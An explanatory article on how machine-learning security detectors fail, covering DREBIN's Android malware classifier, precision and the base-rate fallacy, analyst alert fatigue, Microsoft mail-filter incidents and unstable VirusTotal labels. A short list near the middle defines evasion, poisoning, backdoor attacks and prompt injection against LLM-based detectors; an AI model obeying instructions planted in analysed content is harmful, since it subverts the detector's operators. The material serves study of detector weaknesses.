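# How machine learning fails in security work: false alarms, bad labels, drift, evasion and poisoning, and which of these problems have been solved

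## How learned detectors work and why security is hard for them

Machine learning models in security learn from past examples to judge whether a file, an email or a piece of network traffic is malicious. In the older method, an analyst studies a known attack and writes a signature, which is a pattern, such as a string of bytes, that identifies the attack. For a learned detector, a training program instead derives a scoring rule from thousands of examples, and the detector flags any item whose score passes a threshold. Companies and researchers use such detectors against malware (malicious software), network intrusions, spam and phishing. They use related models to look for vulnerabilities, the programming mistakes that attackers exploit.

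*SoK*, a survey of security research (Jiang, Nagra and Ahammad, 2016), traces the idea of learned detectors to a 1987 paper on intrusion detection by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, and dates the field's faster growth from 2008. There is now so much material to check that there is little alternative to using them. Google reports that Play Protect, Android's built-in malware scanner, scans more than 350 billion apps a day (presumably counting the same app again on every phone that has it). In 2025 its real-time scanning identified over 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google's own store.

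Many problems can arise between collecting training examples and raising an alert, and many have little to do with the choice of algorithm. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2024) surveys these problems in the order a developer would meet them. That order is easiest to understand after following a single item through the process.

### One app, from collection to alert

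Some Android apps look like games but secretly send text messages to expensive premium numbers. In *Drebin*, Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) built a detector for such apps whose arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand. *Don't Trust Us* (2026) still uses the same kind of classifier, trained on 38,992 apps from 2024 and the first half of 2025.

The first step is to collect apps, and Arp and colleagues gathered 131,611 of them between August 2010 and October 2012. Most came from Google's store, and the rest from Chinese and Russian app markets, malware forums and security blogs.

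Each app then needs a label, the recorded verdict that the detector learns from and that researchers later grade it against. Arp and colleagues sent every app to VirusTotal, a service that runs a file past many antivirus engines. *MH-1M* (2025), an Android malware dataset, gives the number of engines as more than 65. Arp and colleagues looked at ten of them and labelled an app malicious if at least two flagged it. They also removed adware, which they considered neither clearly malicious nor clearly harmless. That left 123,453 harmless apps and 5,560 malicious ones. The cut-off is a judgement call, and other researchers use different ones. In *McNdroid* (2026), a dataset of apps from 2013 to 2025, an app with no detections counts as harmless and an app with four or more counts as malware, so apps with one to three belong to neither class.

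A model cannot read an app directly. It needs numbers, and feature extraction produces them. DREBIN inspects two things without running the app: the manifest, a file in which the app declares its parts and the permissions it wants, and the program code. From these it collects eight sets of text strings:

- hardware the app asks for
- permissions it requests
- names of its components
- system events it listens for
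- calls to restricted system functions
- permissions it actually uses
- calls to functions that are common in malware
- network addresses

This gave roughly 545,000 different strings across the whole dataset. Each app becomes a row of that many zeros and ones, with a 1 for every string it contains. The fake game has a 1 at `SEND_SMS`, the permission to send text messages, and a 0 almost everywhere else.

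*The Android Malware Handbook* (Han, Mandujano and colleagues, 2023) describes two other kinds of features. Some count how often an app calls a function, whereas DREBIN records only whether the call is there. Others, called dynamic features, come from running the app in a sealed test environment and recording what it does. Dynamic features can reveal code that an app loads only while running, but they are slow to collect. In one comparison of malware detectors cited by Ceschin and colleagues, dynamic analysis took 526 seconds per file, compared with 0.09 seconds for static features.

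Training turns the labelled rows into a model. DREBIN uses a linear support vector machine, a method that looks for the boundary that separates the two classes with the widest possible margin. The result is one weight *w* for each string *s*, and the score of an app *x* is the sum of the weights of the strings it contains:

*f(x)* = Σ *w*ₛ, over all strings *s* in *x*

The detector flags the app if *f(x)* is greater than a threshold *t*. For example, FakeInstaller is a malware family that hides in repackaged copies of popular apps and sends premium messages. Five strings added an average of 3.55 in total to the scores of its members: the call `sendSMS` (1.12), the permission `SEND_SMS` (0.84), the telephone hardware (0.57), the call `sendTextMessage` (0.52) and the permission to read the phone's state (0.50). The heavy computation happens on a separate machine, and the phone receives only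 the finished model, which is about 280 kilobytes.

Someone still has to choose *t*. Arp and colleagues set it so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless apps, and it then caught 94% of the malware in the held-out test data. They split the data at random, so the test apps came from the same years as the training apps. The 94% therefore does not measure how well the detector would do on the following year's malware.

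When the score passes the threshold, the detector raises an alert. DREBIN also shows the user which strings pushed the score up, so a person can decide whether an app has a good reason to send text messages. Most of the harmless apps it wrongly flagged did use text messages and sensitive data. Gappusin was the one large malware family it could not reliably catch. Apps in that family mainly download other malicious apps and have few suspicious features themselves.

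The last step is retraining. Once someone has determined the correct label for a new app, the developers can add the app to the training data and recompute the weights. Until then, a string that never occurred in the training data has no weight, so it cannot affect the score.

### Grading a detector

The table below shows invented results for a detector that examined 1,000 apps, 100 of them malicious. This kind of table is called a confusion matrix.

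| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 18 | 882 | 900 |

Four measures come straight out of it:

- Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of malicious items that the detector flags: 90/100, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: 18/900, or 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are really malicious: 90/108, or about 83%.
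- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here it is about 0.87, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The false-positive rate is the 18 false alarms divided by all harmless apps, which is 2% here. It is easily confused with the share of alerts that are false, which is the same 18 divided by all alerts, or about 17%. The gap between them depends on the base rate, the share of all examined items that are malicious. The base rate here is 10%, and if attacks were rarer, precision would fall even if the detector stayed the same.

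Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure of a detector. In an example from Ceschin and colleagues, two of ten items are malicious, so a detector that flags nothing is 80% accurate but useless. F1 would be zero for that detector, but it treats precision and recall as equally important, which they rarely are in practice. Raising the threshold usually reduces false alarms but causes the detector to miss more attacks. Ceschin and colleagues point out that on a home computer, a detector that blocks Microsoft Word may do more damage than one that misses some malware. The operator of a more sensitive system might prefer extra false alarms to missed attacks.

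### Classifiers and anomaly detectors

DREBIN is a classifier, so it uses examples of both classes to learn what separates them. An anomaly detector, or outlier detector, learns from normal data only. It builds a description of ordinary behaviour, such as which machines in an office usually contact each other, and flags anything that differs too much from it. One common method, the one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around the region where the training data are densest and treats everything outside it as anomalous.

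This approach needs no examples of attacks, and in principle it can flag a kind of attack that nobody has seen before. Ceschin and colleagues recommend it when malicious examples are too scarce to train a classifier, and they judge it better at catching new threats. A serious weakness, which they also mention, is that the model contains no information about attacks, so it is hard to explain why an alert matters. The machine that suddenly contacts forty others may be spreading malware, or it may belong to an administrator who is installing an update.

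### What sets security apart

Recognising animals in photographs is easier than detecting attacks. Cats are common, and anyone can label a picture of one in a second. Next year's cats will look like this year's, and they won't change their appearance to fool the program.

Security lacks each of these conveniences. Attacks are rare, often dozens among thousands of harmless items. Reliable labels take expert work and arrive late, sometimes weeks after the item. *CITADEL (2025)*, which proposes a way to update malware detectors with few labels, starts from the premise that the volume of Android malware makes sustained labelling impractical. The data also change. In the conference talk *Spotting the Differences*, Ceschin (2023) noted that 68% of the phishing emails Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next.

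Much of this change is deliberate, because attackers study what gets blocked and alter what they send. Researchers were slow to design for such attackers. In security papers from 2008 to 2015, Jiang and colleagues counted 58 uses of learning from labelled data against attackers who make no attempt to escape detection, 18 against attackers who know about the detector and try to evade it, and none against attackers who also try to mislead or poison it. Many of the papers assumed that training and test data come from the same statistical distribution, which Jiang and colleagues considered highly unlikely in the real world.

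### Sommer and Paxson's argument

The best-known statement of why this matters is *Outside the Closed World*, a 2010 paper by the network security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson. They asked why hardly anybody used anomaly detection on networks in practice, despite a great many papers on it, while machine learning was doing well in product recommendation, text recognition and spam filtering.

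They argued that learning is good at judging similarity. A recommendation system finds products similar to those a customer has already bought, and a spam filter uses many examples of spam and ordinary mail to judge which a new message resembles more. Finding a novel attack is close to the reverse, since the system must recognise something because it resembles nothing in the training data. To do that with examples of normal traffic alone, it has to assume that those examples cover everything normal and that anything else is an attack. This assumption is the "closed world" of the title, and Sommer and Paxson argued that it does not hold on real networks. Ordinary traffic varies enormously, and most of what is odd in it is harmless.

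Sommer and Paxson argue that several other difficulties make this worse. A bad book recommendation does almost no harm, but every false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack may do far more damage. Good public data for training and testing are scarce, which also makes sound evaluation hard. The detector reports a deviation, while the operator wants to know whether somebody is attacking, a mismatch they call the "semantic gap". They still saw a place for learning in security, and advised researchers to define narrowly what attack they want to find and to understand why the detector reports what it does.

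DREBIN's results fit the first half of Sommer and Paxson's argument well. Arp and colleagues took each of the 20 largest malware families in turn and removed all its members from the training data. The detector then had difficulty recognising that family. When they put just ten examples back, average detection rose by more than 25 percent, and the detector identified three families perfectly. A few examples help this much because members of a family are often the same app with slight changes. Since the experiment tested a classifier, it supports Sommer and Paxson's view of what learning does well more than their pessimism about anomaly detection, which was their main target.

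Ceschin and colleagues similarly call a learned model "a type of signature", only weighted and more general, and they reject the common advertising claim that such a model detects "zero-day" attacks, meaning attacks nobody knew before. Whether the claim holds depends on what counts as new. A classifier will catch plenty of malware files that did not exist yesterday, since most new malware is a variation on the old. But it has no basis for detecting an attack whose features were all absent from its training data. The comparison with signatures is almost literally true for DREBIN. It is looser for a neural network that derives its own features from raw bytes, though those features also come from past examples.

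### A stream of problems

Ceschin and colleagues released their survey as a preprint in 2020 and published the journal version in March 2024. They aim to show where research on learned detectors goes wrong, suggest remedies where they know of any, and give developers and reviewers a checklist. They draw most of their examples from malware detection and acknowledge that their own earlier work has many of the same faults.

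Their central claim is that many of the mistakes come from ignoring time. The usual way to test a model is to shuffle a dataset, train on one part and test on the other. Security data do not arrive shuffled. They arrive as a stream, one item after another without end, and a detector must judge each item using only what came before. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2022), in *Fast & Furious*, turned this into a procedure for Android malware, with apps in the order of their first appearance on VirusTotal:

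1. Take the next app in the stream.
2. Extract its features, using an extractor built from earlier apps.
3. Predict whether it is malicious, using a model trained on earlier apps.
4. Use the prediction to check for signs that the data have changed.
5. If there is no sign of change, update the model with the app. If there is a warning, also set the app aside in a buffer. If the change is confirmed, rebuild both the extractor and the model from the buffer.

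This procedure is much closer to how a real antivirus product operates than a shuffled test is. It still makes one simplifying assumption, that correct labels are available immediately for the update in the fifth step. The 2024 survey treats the delay in getting labels as a separate problem.

The survey by Ceschin and colleagues follows the pipeline in order. It starts with data collection, where the problems are test information that leaks into training, unreliable labels, the imbalance between harmless and malicious items, and how large a dataset needs to be. The part on feature extraction covers the resources different methods need, extractors that go out of date, and features that an attacker can easily change. The part on models mainly covers changing data and attacks on the model. The part on evaluation covers misleading measures, unfair comparisons between detectors, and late labels.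 It also separates detectors that must decide instantly on a user's machine from those that can run more slowly in a laboratory.

Some of the failures that matter most need nobody to attack the detector itself:

- False alarms can swamp the real alerts when attacks are rare.
- Labels can be wrong or disputed, and label delay is the time between an item's arrival and the moment a trustworthy label for it exists.
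- Sampling bias is a difference between the data collected for a study and the data met in use.
- A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a feature that separates the classes in the dataset but has nothing to do with the threat.
- Leakage, or data snooping, is information reaching the model in training that it would not have in use.
- Concept drift is a change over time in the data or in how features relate to the correct label.

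Others are the work of an opponent who has the detector in mind:

- Evasion is altering a malicious item so that an already trained detector passes it.
- Poisoning is tampering with the data or labels from which a detector learns. In a backdoor attack, one form of it, the detector misjudges items that carry a chosen mark and judges all others normally.
- Prompt injection affects detectors built on large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can follow instructions: the attacker puts text inside the analysed item that the model takes as an instruction.

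## Rare attacks and the flood of false alarms

Nearly everything a network detector examines is harmless, so even a small false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than there are attacks. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's error rates alone and ignoring how rare attacks are. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* illustrates the fallacy with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If the disease affects one person in 10,000, somebody who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

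The right figure for a detector comes from counting. Suppose it examines *N* items:

- *N* × base rate of them are malicious, and the detector flags a share of these equal to its recall.
- *N* × (1 − base rate) are harmless, and the detector flags a share of these equal to its false-positive rate.

Dividing the flagged malicious items by all flagged items cancels *N* and leaves:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

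If a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate scans a million events, 100 of them malicious, it will catch 99 attacks. It will also flag 1% of the 999,900 harmless events, which is 9,999 false alarms. Its precision is 99/10,098, or about 1%.

For half the alarms to be real, there must be as many true alarms as false ones. The false-positive rate must then be recall × base rate / (1 − base rate), which is 0.99 × 0.0001 / 0.9999, or about 0.0099%. That allows one false alarm per 10,100 harmless events, about a hundredth of the current rate. Better recall would hardly help. If the detector caught all 100 attacks but kept its 1% false-positive rate, precision would still be about 1%.

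The next table shows the same detector on a million items at different base rates.

| Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 10% | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

DREBIN's 94% recall at a 1% false-positive rate gives a precision of about 81% on its own dataset, where 4.3% of the apps were malicious. If one app in a thousand were malicious, precision would be under 9%.

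### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

In his 2000 paper, Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, which might write a million audit records a day (log entries of what users and programs do). He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. If every ten records count as one event, the site has 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions.

With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of the alarms at this site are real. If recall drops to 70%, the share is still 58%. But if the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the site gets 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of its alarms are real. At that point, Axelsson wrote, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". He concluded that an intrusion detector is limited much more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise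 attacks.

The number of false alarms that is tolerable depends on the person reading them. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, so he used research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. That research suggested that most people have stopped trusting an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false.

He then compared his requirement of 1 in 100,000 with published test results. Several detectors, including all the anomaly detectors he plotted, had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. A few systems came close, including two learned detectors that examined programs' calls to the operating system and the best signature-based system in an evaluation for DARPA, the US military research agency. Axelsson could not check the DARPA result because export restrictions kept him from getting the data. The evaluation also used simulated background traffic.

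Axelsson said his inputs were guesses, so the exact requirement shouldn't be taken too seriously. The general conclusion is more reliable, because a site would need ten times as many intrusions per event to tolerate a false-positive rate ten times higher. He expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers write more logs and he doubted that intrusions would increase as quickly. But he thought it would take as much work to prove that detectors could never meet the requirement as to prove that they could.

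### Why the usual graphs look so good

On the million events above, the detector with 1% precision is 99% accurate. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve is a better regarded measure, but it can mislead in the same way. To draw one, a researcher moves the detector's threshold from strict to lax and plots recall against the false-positive rate at each setting. A good detector's curve climbs steeply towards the top left corner, where recall is 100% and there are no false alarms. Recall depends only on the malicious items and the false-positive rate only on the harmless ones, so the curve does not reflect the proportion between the two. Having a hundred times as many harmless items of the same kind would not change it.

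With 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the example detector sits almost in the top-left corner of the ROC plot, where a perfect detector would be. Researchers often summarise a ROC curve by the area under it, which is at most 1, and a curve of the usual shape through this point has an area of at least 0.99. On a precision-recall curve, the same detector lies near the bottom because its precision is only 1%.

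Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, plotted a ROC curve and a precision-recall curve from the same scores on an artificial dataset with a class ratio of 1 to 100. The ROC curve looked excellent, but the precision-recall curve showed that the detector would be impractical for many security tasks.

A ROC curve is still correct, and it can be useful if the reader looks at the very low false-positive rates. Axelsson ended the horizontal axis of some of his curves at a false-positive rate of 0.0001, which makes the relevant differences visible. Precision-recall curves can also mislead, because precision depends on the share of malicious items in the test set, and researchers often use unrealistic shares. It is safer to measure recall and the false-positive rate, then calculate precision using the base rate expected in actual use.

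### Imbalance in the training data

"Class imbalance" properly refers to data that contains very few attacks, though researchers often use the term for the base-rate problem too. When a training set is imbalanced, a learning method that minimises its total number of errors can do quite well by ignoring the attacks. This makes the model worse, whereas the base-rate problem affects even a model that learned well.

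Ceschin and colleagues describe several remedies for imbalanced training data. Undersampling removes examples of the more common class, while oversampling creates synthetic examples of the rarer one. Cost-sensitive learning makes some errors count for more than others during training. Undersampling can easily harm the model, because it may delete most of the examples from a malware family or a period. Ceschin and colleagues therefore recommend removing examples in a way that preserves the proportions of the subgroups within each period.

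None of these methods changes how many attacks a deployed model will face, and resampling can make its scores easier to misread. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of malicious and harmless events gives an event a 99% probability of being malicious. That may be accurate for the balanced data, but where only one event in 10,000 is malicious, the same evidence supports a probability of about 1%.

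The base-rate fallacy is a mistake in reading a metric, even one that is well chosen and correctly measured, and retraining the model won't help. Choosing a poor metric is a separate mistake, which can be fixed by reporting a better one.

### The people who read the alarms

Larger organisations send their alarms to a security operations centre, a team that watches the network and investigates anything suspicious. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21, from seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is an estimate by one interviewee, who added that "we still have to look at them".

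Alert fatigue is the loss of attention and trust caused by too many alarms. Alahmadi and colleagues illustrate its possible consequences with the 2013 break-in at the US retailer Target. Target had recently bought a $1.6 million malware detector. It detected the attackers' malware, and staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Target's security staff had also switched off the function that would have deleted the malware automatically. Nobody can be sure that earlier false alarms caused this, but Alahmadi and colleagues report that most security operations centres avoid automatic responses because they don't trust the alarms.

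The interviews also showed that "false positive" covers two different things. Sometimes a tool raises an alarm when no security event has happened. In other cases, which analysts call benign triggers, the tool has found what it was built to detect, but the cause is legitimate. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm.

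In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues counted these categories at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Its network monitor raised 115.6 million alerts between April 2018 and July 2022, at a rate of 24,000 to 134,000 a day, for a security team of nine. About 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack. Benign triggers made up 49%, and at least 27% were attempted attacks that failed.

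The precision calculated from these figures depends on what the centre wants to find. If only successful attacks count, precision is 0.01%. If failed attempts count too, it is at least 27%, and if benign triggers count as correct detections, it is at least 76%. The number of alerts is a poor guide to the number of attacks. In one break-in in November 2021, the captured server made 1,069 login attempts on other machines, and each produced a separate alert.

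The centre received too many network alerts, and four of the 11 successful attacks in the period left no trace in them. Yang and colleagues studied a single research network that is unusually open to outsiders, so the proportions may differ in a company.

Most of this evidence concerns hand-written rules. The alerts in Illinois came from a rule engine, and only two of the 20 people in Alahmadi and colleagues' survey said they used tools based on machine learning. The formula for precision applies to both rules and learned models, but these studies can't show whether learned detectors produce more or fewer false alarms than rules do.

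People sort real alarms from false ones fairly well. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at a European centre six cases built from real alarms there. The analysts decided correctly 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted which analysts would explain their decisions correctly. The study was small and covered only one centre, but an analyst who closes an alarm without knowing why it went off is badly placed to prevent it from recurring.

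### When the filter acts by itself

A false alarm in an operations centre takes up someone's time. A mail filter usually acts without human review, so its false positives are messages that people don't receive. The main difficulty with mail filtering is that one bad update can affect a very large number of customers at once. Rarity matters less because spam is common.

Microsoft's business mail service, Exchange Online, had two such incidents in April and May 2025, and Microsoft blamed a machine learning model for both. From 22 to 24 April the model marked legitimate emails with Adobe links as spam, apparently because they resembled spam, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*. On 25 April mail from Gmail accounts began to go into quarantine, and the problem was fixed at the beginning of May, according to BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025).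 One customer reported in the forum thread *Gmail Emails Randomly Quarantined in Microsoft 365 with High Confidence Phish* that the same email had reached one recipient and gone into quarantine for another. A few months earlier, Microsoft had attributed a similar problem with outgoing mail to a change in the model that filters it, according to a statement passed on in AppRiver's *Users' outbound Exchange Online email messages may be incorrectly flagged as spam* (2024).

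In 2026 Microsoft blamed rules for two further incidents. Its service notice *EX1227432* (2026) attributes a week of wrongly quarantined mail in February to an updated rule for web addresses, meant to catch more sophisticated phishing. Customers could do little about it because a high-confidence phishing verdict overrides most of their own settings for trusted senders, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails*. From 6 to 9 November, Outlook.com and Hotmail refused some mail from business domains. Heaton (2026), in *Hotmail spent a weekend refusing mail from domains without DMARC*, quotes Microsoft blaming a faulty update to its spam rules. Independent tests found that the affected domains lacked a DMARC record, a public setting that tells other mail services how to check a domain's mail.

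An average false-positive rate would be a poor warning of any of this, because a filter can wrongly block only one legitimate message in a thousand overall and still block everything from a particular small company. Microsoft ended the November incident by rolling the update back. Releasing updates to a few customers first would limit the damage from mistakes in both rules and learned models, though it wouldn't make either more accurate.

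### Which remedies lower the error

The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold until false alarms are rare enough, and accept more missed attacks. This moves the detector to another point on the same ROC curve without improving it. The trade is worthwhile only if enough recall remains at a false-positive rate of, say, 1 in 100,000, and readers can't infer that from a result reported at 1%.

Showing that a false-positive rate is so low also takes a lot of data. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* independent harmless items, its false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Supporting a claim of 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 harmless items without a false alarm. *Dos and Don'ts* adds that researchers sometimes choose the threshold using the test data. Real traffic is so varied that the same threshold may give a different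 false-positive rate in use.

Combining independent evidence can help much more. Suppose a second detector, also with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, examines the same million events, and an alarm goes off only when both detectors flag an event. If their errors are unrelated, 98 true alarms and about 100 false ones remain, so precision rises from 1% to almost 50%, with one more attack missed. But if the second detector repeats 10% of the first one's false alarms, about 1,000 remain and precision is only 9%.

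A company's own vulnerability scanner is a benign trigger that behaves like an intruder looking for a way in, so two detectors that both watch network traffic will probably both flag it. A list of the company's scanners is better evidence than a second detector watching the same traffic. In one of Moosmann and colleagues' cases, a scheduled scan had set off 15 alerts, and the case was trivial for anyone who knew the machine's role. Erbacher, in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues for analysing false positives as thoroughly as true positives, which is how a team would find such causes.

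Roelofs and co-authors (2024) tested a model that combines many weak alerts, using data from a company with more than 50,000 employees. They report that it found all 592 attacks in the data with two false positives, a precision of 99.7%. The result comes from one company, and the count can include only attacks that somebody had identified. A model that takes alerts as its input also can't find an attack that triggers none, like the four in Illinois.

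Automated triage can group, rank or close alerts, and these have different effects. Grouping a thousand alerts from one server into a single case saves a great deal of reading without changing any verdict. Ranking puts the most likely attacks at the top, which helps if the team can't read everything, but the false alarms are still further down the list. Automatic closing removes false alarms from the analyst's screen, but it is a second detector, and any real attack it closes is missed. The same distinctions apply when an LLM does the triage.

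*Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a paper on designing rules for network intrusion detection, repeats the criticism that using machine learning to clean up a flood of alerts is an "end of pipe" solution, because it deals with the alerts only after they have been produced. More specific rules produce fewer alerts in the first place, but they miss variants that broader rules would catch, as Axelsson pointed out about signatures.

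The most promising of these approaches is to add information that the first detector lacked, since this can remove false alarms without missing many more attacks. But a triage model that learns from past cases needs reliable verdicts on them, and Moosmann and colleagues' analysts were wrong in about one case in six. Yang and colleagues also say that failed attacks and benign triggers add noise to the labels these models learn from, because they don't fit neatly under either "malicious" or "harmless".

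## Labels that are wrong, disputed or late

A detector learns whatever distinction its labels make, including the mistakes. If every app made with some harmless toolkit is labeled malicious, the detector will learn to flag apps made with that toolkit. A test with labels from the same source will then count these false alarms as correct detections.

Some researchers label items by origin, treating everything on a blacklist as malicious and everything in an app store as harmless. Ceschin and colleagues call these strong assumptions, because even well-known download sites have carried programs with malware hidden inside. Many researchers instead use VirusTotal, which reports how many antivirus engines flag an item, such as 34 of 72. The researcher then decides how many are enough to label it malicious.

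Researchers do not agree on how many VirusTotal engines must flag a file before it is labeled malicious. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal. Fifty treated a file as malicious if a single engine flagged it, nine required two to four engines, and 15 required five or more. Ten relied on a hand-picked group of trusted engines. Of the 115 papers, 104 used only one scan of each file, although the number of engines that flag a file can change over time.

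*McNdroid* follows a common rule for Android apps. It labels an app harmless if it has zero detections and malware if it has four or more, and leaves out the apps in between. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) applied the same rule to about a million apps from 2013 to 2025.

### One app on two dates

Salem (2020), in *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection*, examined 100 apps from 2019 by hand and judged ten of them malicious. On 27 September 2019, five engines flagged one of these ten apps, but on 8 November only three flagged the same file.

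Most of the change came from VirusTotal's choice of engines. ESET-NOD32, Fortinet and Ikarus had flagged the app in September, but the November report didn't include them. A fourth engine, Cyren, had changed its verdict from harmless to malicious, so the number of engines flagging the app fell from 5 to 3.

| Labelling rule | 27 September, 5 detections | 8 November, 3 detections |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious if at least 1 | Malicious | Malicious |
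| Malicious if at least 4 | Malicious | Harmless |
| Malicious if at least 6 | Harmless | Harmless |
| Harmless if 0, malicious if at least 4 | Malicious | Left out |

Another malicious app fell from six detections to one, again mainly because engines had disappeared from the report. With a threshold of four detections, eight of the ten malicious apps were labeled malicious in September and six in November. Ten apps are far too few for a reliable rate, but they show how a label can change without anyone learning anything new about the app. Salem could not find out why VirusTotal had dropped the engines.

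Labels also affect what researchers conclude about detectors. Salem repeatedly trained DREBIN's method on 6,172 apps, using labels from several published rules, and tested it on the hand-checked apps. With the same features and algorithm, the method looked promising under some rules and poor under others. Results also varied between scans two weeks apart.

### How much verdicts change

Zhu and colleagues made the most detailed measurement of these changes. They had 65 engines scan 14,423 Windows program files, all new to VirusTotal, every day for over a year. Engines reversed more than half of their verdict changes the next day. Most changes followed an update to the engine, but in about 15% of cases the same version, with the same update date, gave a different verdict.

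Combining the engines with a suitable threshold removes much of this instability. A threshold of one was the most popular rule in the survey but one of the worst choices, since about 42% of the files changed class at some point during the year. With a threshold of two, only about 3% did, because changes in different engines tended to cancel out. Very high thresholds were also unstable.

Longer-term evidence from Android is similar, though labels from some years were less stable. Haque and colleagues compared the detection counts stored in AndroZoo, a large research collection of Android apps, with newer counts from VirusTotal. Of 369,906 apps labelled as malware because they had at least four detections, 0.8% now had none and counted as harmless. Among the apps from 2017 the figure was 5%, and about a quarter had lost more than half their detections. Some of these must have dropped below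 four without reaching zero, so the 0.8% understates how many apps would lose their malware label under the same rule today.

It is hard to say how long labels take to settle. Ceschin and colleagues cite evidence that they may need 20 or 30 days. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018), a study of how to test malware classifiers fairly, relies on an earlier measurement of about a year. Zhu and colleagues found that individual antivirus engines never really settled, and saw little benefit in watching them for months. These findings differ partly because they depend on what has to stay the same, since a combined label can be steady while the individual engines' verdicts keep changing.

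### Errors that waiting does not correct

A label that stays the same for years can still be wrong. One of Salem's students made a malicious copy of K9 Mail, an open-source email app, as coursework. No antivirus engine on VirusTotal flagged it for three years, even when it was rescanned. Antivirus companies may never have had a reason to look closely at a student's coursework, and the same could be true of malware written for a single victim.

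*MASCOT* (2025), which presents a dataset of malware source code, compiled 1,161 of the programs and sent them to VirusTotal. For 9.9% of them, no engine detected anything, though the programs' own documentation described them as malicious. Freshly compiled programs are probably harder to recognise than malware already in circulation, so this isn't an estimate for ordinary collections. *MALET & Katalina* (Attigah and Igbe, 2026) doesn't treat zero detections as proof that a file is harmless. Of 44,457 undetected macOS files, it labels only 25,835 as harmless with high confidence, based on evidence such as Apple's checks and the developer's identity. The rest aren't necessarily malicious.

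Antivirus engines can wrongly flag harmless files for just as long as they miss malicious ones. Zhu and colleagues ran two harmless programs through obfuscation tools, which make code hard to read and are used both by malware authors and by companies protecting their software. About three-quarters of the engines flagged at least some of the 80 resulting files, and about a quarter of the engines flagged more than 70% of them. When these files were included, no threshold for how many engines must flag a file separated malware from harmless files well, although any threshold from 2 to 15 worked without them.

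Raising the threshold helps less than it seems to, because the engines aren't independent. Zhu and colleagues found groups of engines whose verdicts were almost identical, including a group of five that appeared for both Windows and Android files. If those five flag an app, it passes the four-engine rule, though their verdicts may amount to only one independent judgment. An engine can also be unsuited to the files it scans. VirusTotal's version of BitDefender caught none of the malicious apps in Salem's two hand-checked sets, and it appeared to be a product for old versions of Windows. BitDefender's Android app caught 56.5% of those in the older set and 20% in the newer one.

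In other cases, no later evidence can settle the label. Adware is the usual example, since antivirus companies disagree about how intrusive advertising must be to count as malicious. Salem also found an engine that flagged every app made with App Inventor, a tool for people who can't program.

Nobody caused these errors in order to mislead a detector in training. Deliberately corrupting labels is a form of poisoning. A malware author who hides from antivirus engines does cause a wrong label, but only as a side effect.

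Honest labelling errors cluster in particular kinds of file, such as new malware and obfuscated software. Haque and colleagues cite evidence that clustered errors damage a model more than the same number spread evenly, because the model can learn them as a pattern.

The problem affects websites as well as files. *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested the service's scanners on phishing websites, and even the best missed 30% of them.

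### Reconciling family names

Antivirus engines also name the malware family, which tells a security team what it is dealing with, but they have no common naming scheme. *RawMal-TF* (2025), a malware dataset, gives the example of a file that one engine calls Trojan.Zbot, another Win32/Zbot.B and a third Malware.Generic.

AVClass, the standard tool for this, splits such names into parts and discards the generic ones, such as "Trojan" and "Win32". It then merges known aliases and picks the most common family name, which here is Zbot. Euphony does a similar job for Android. According to Ceschin and colleagues, both tools had F1 scores above 90% in tests by their own developers.

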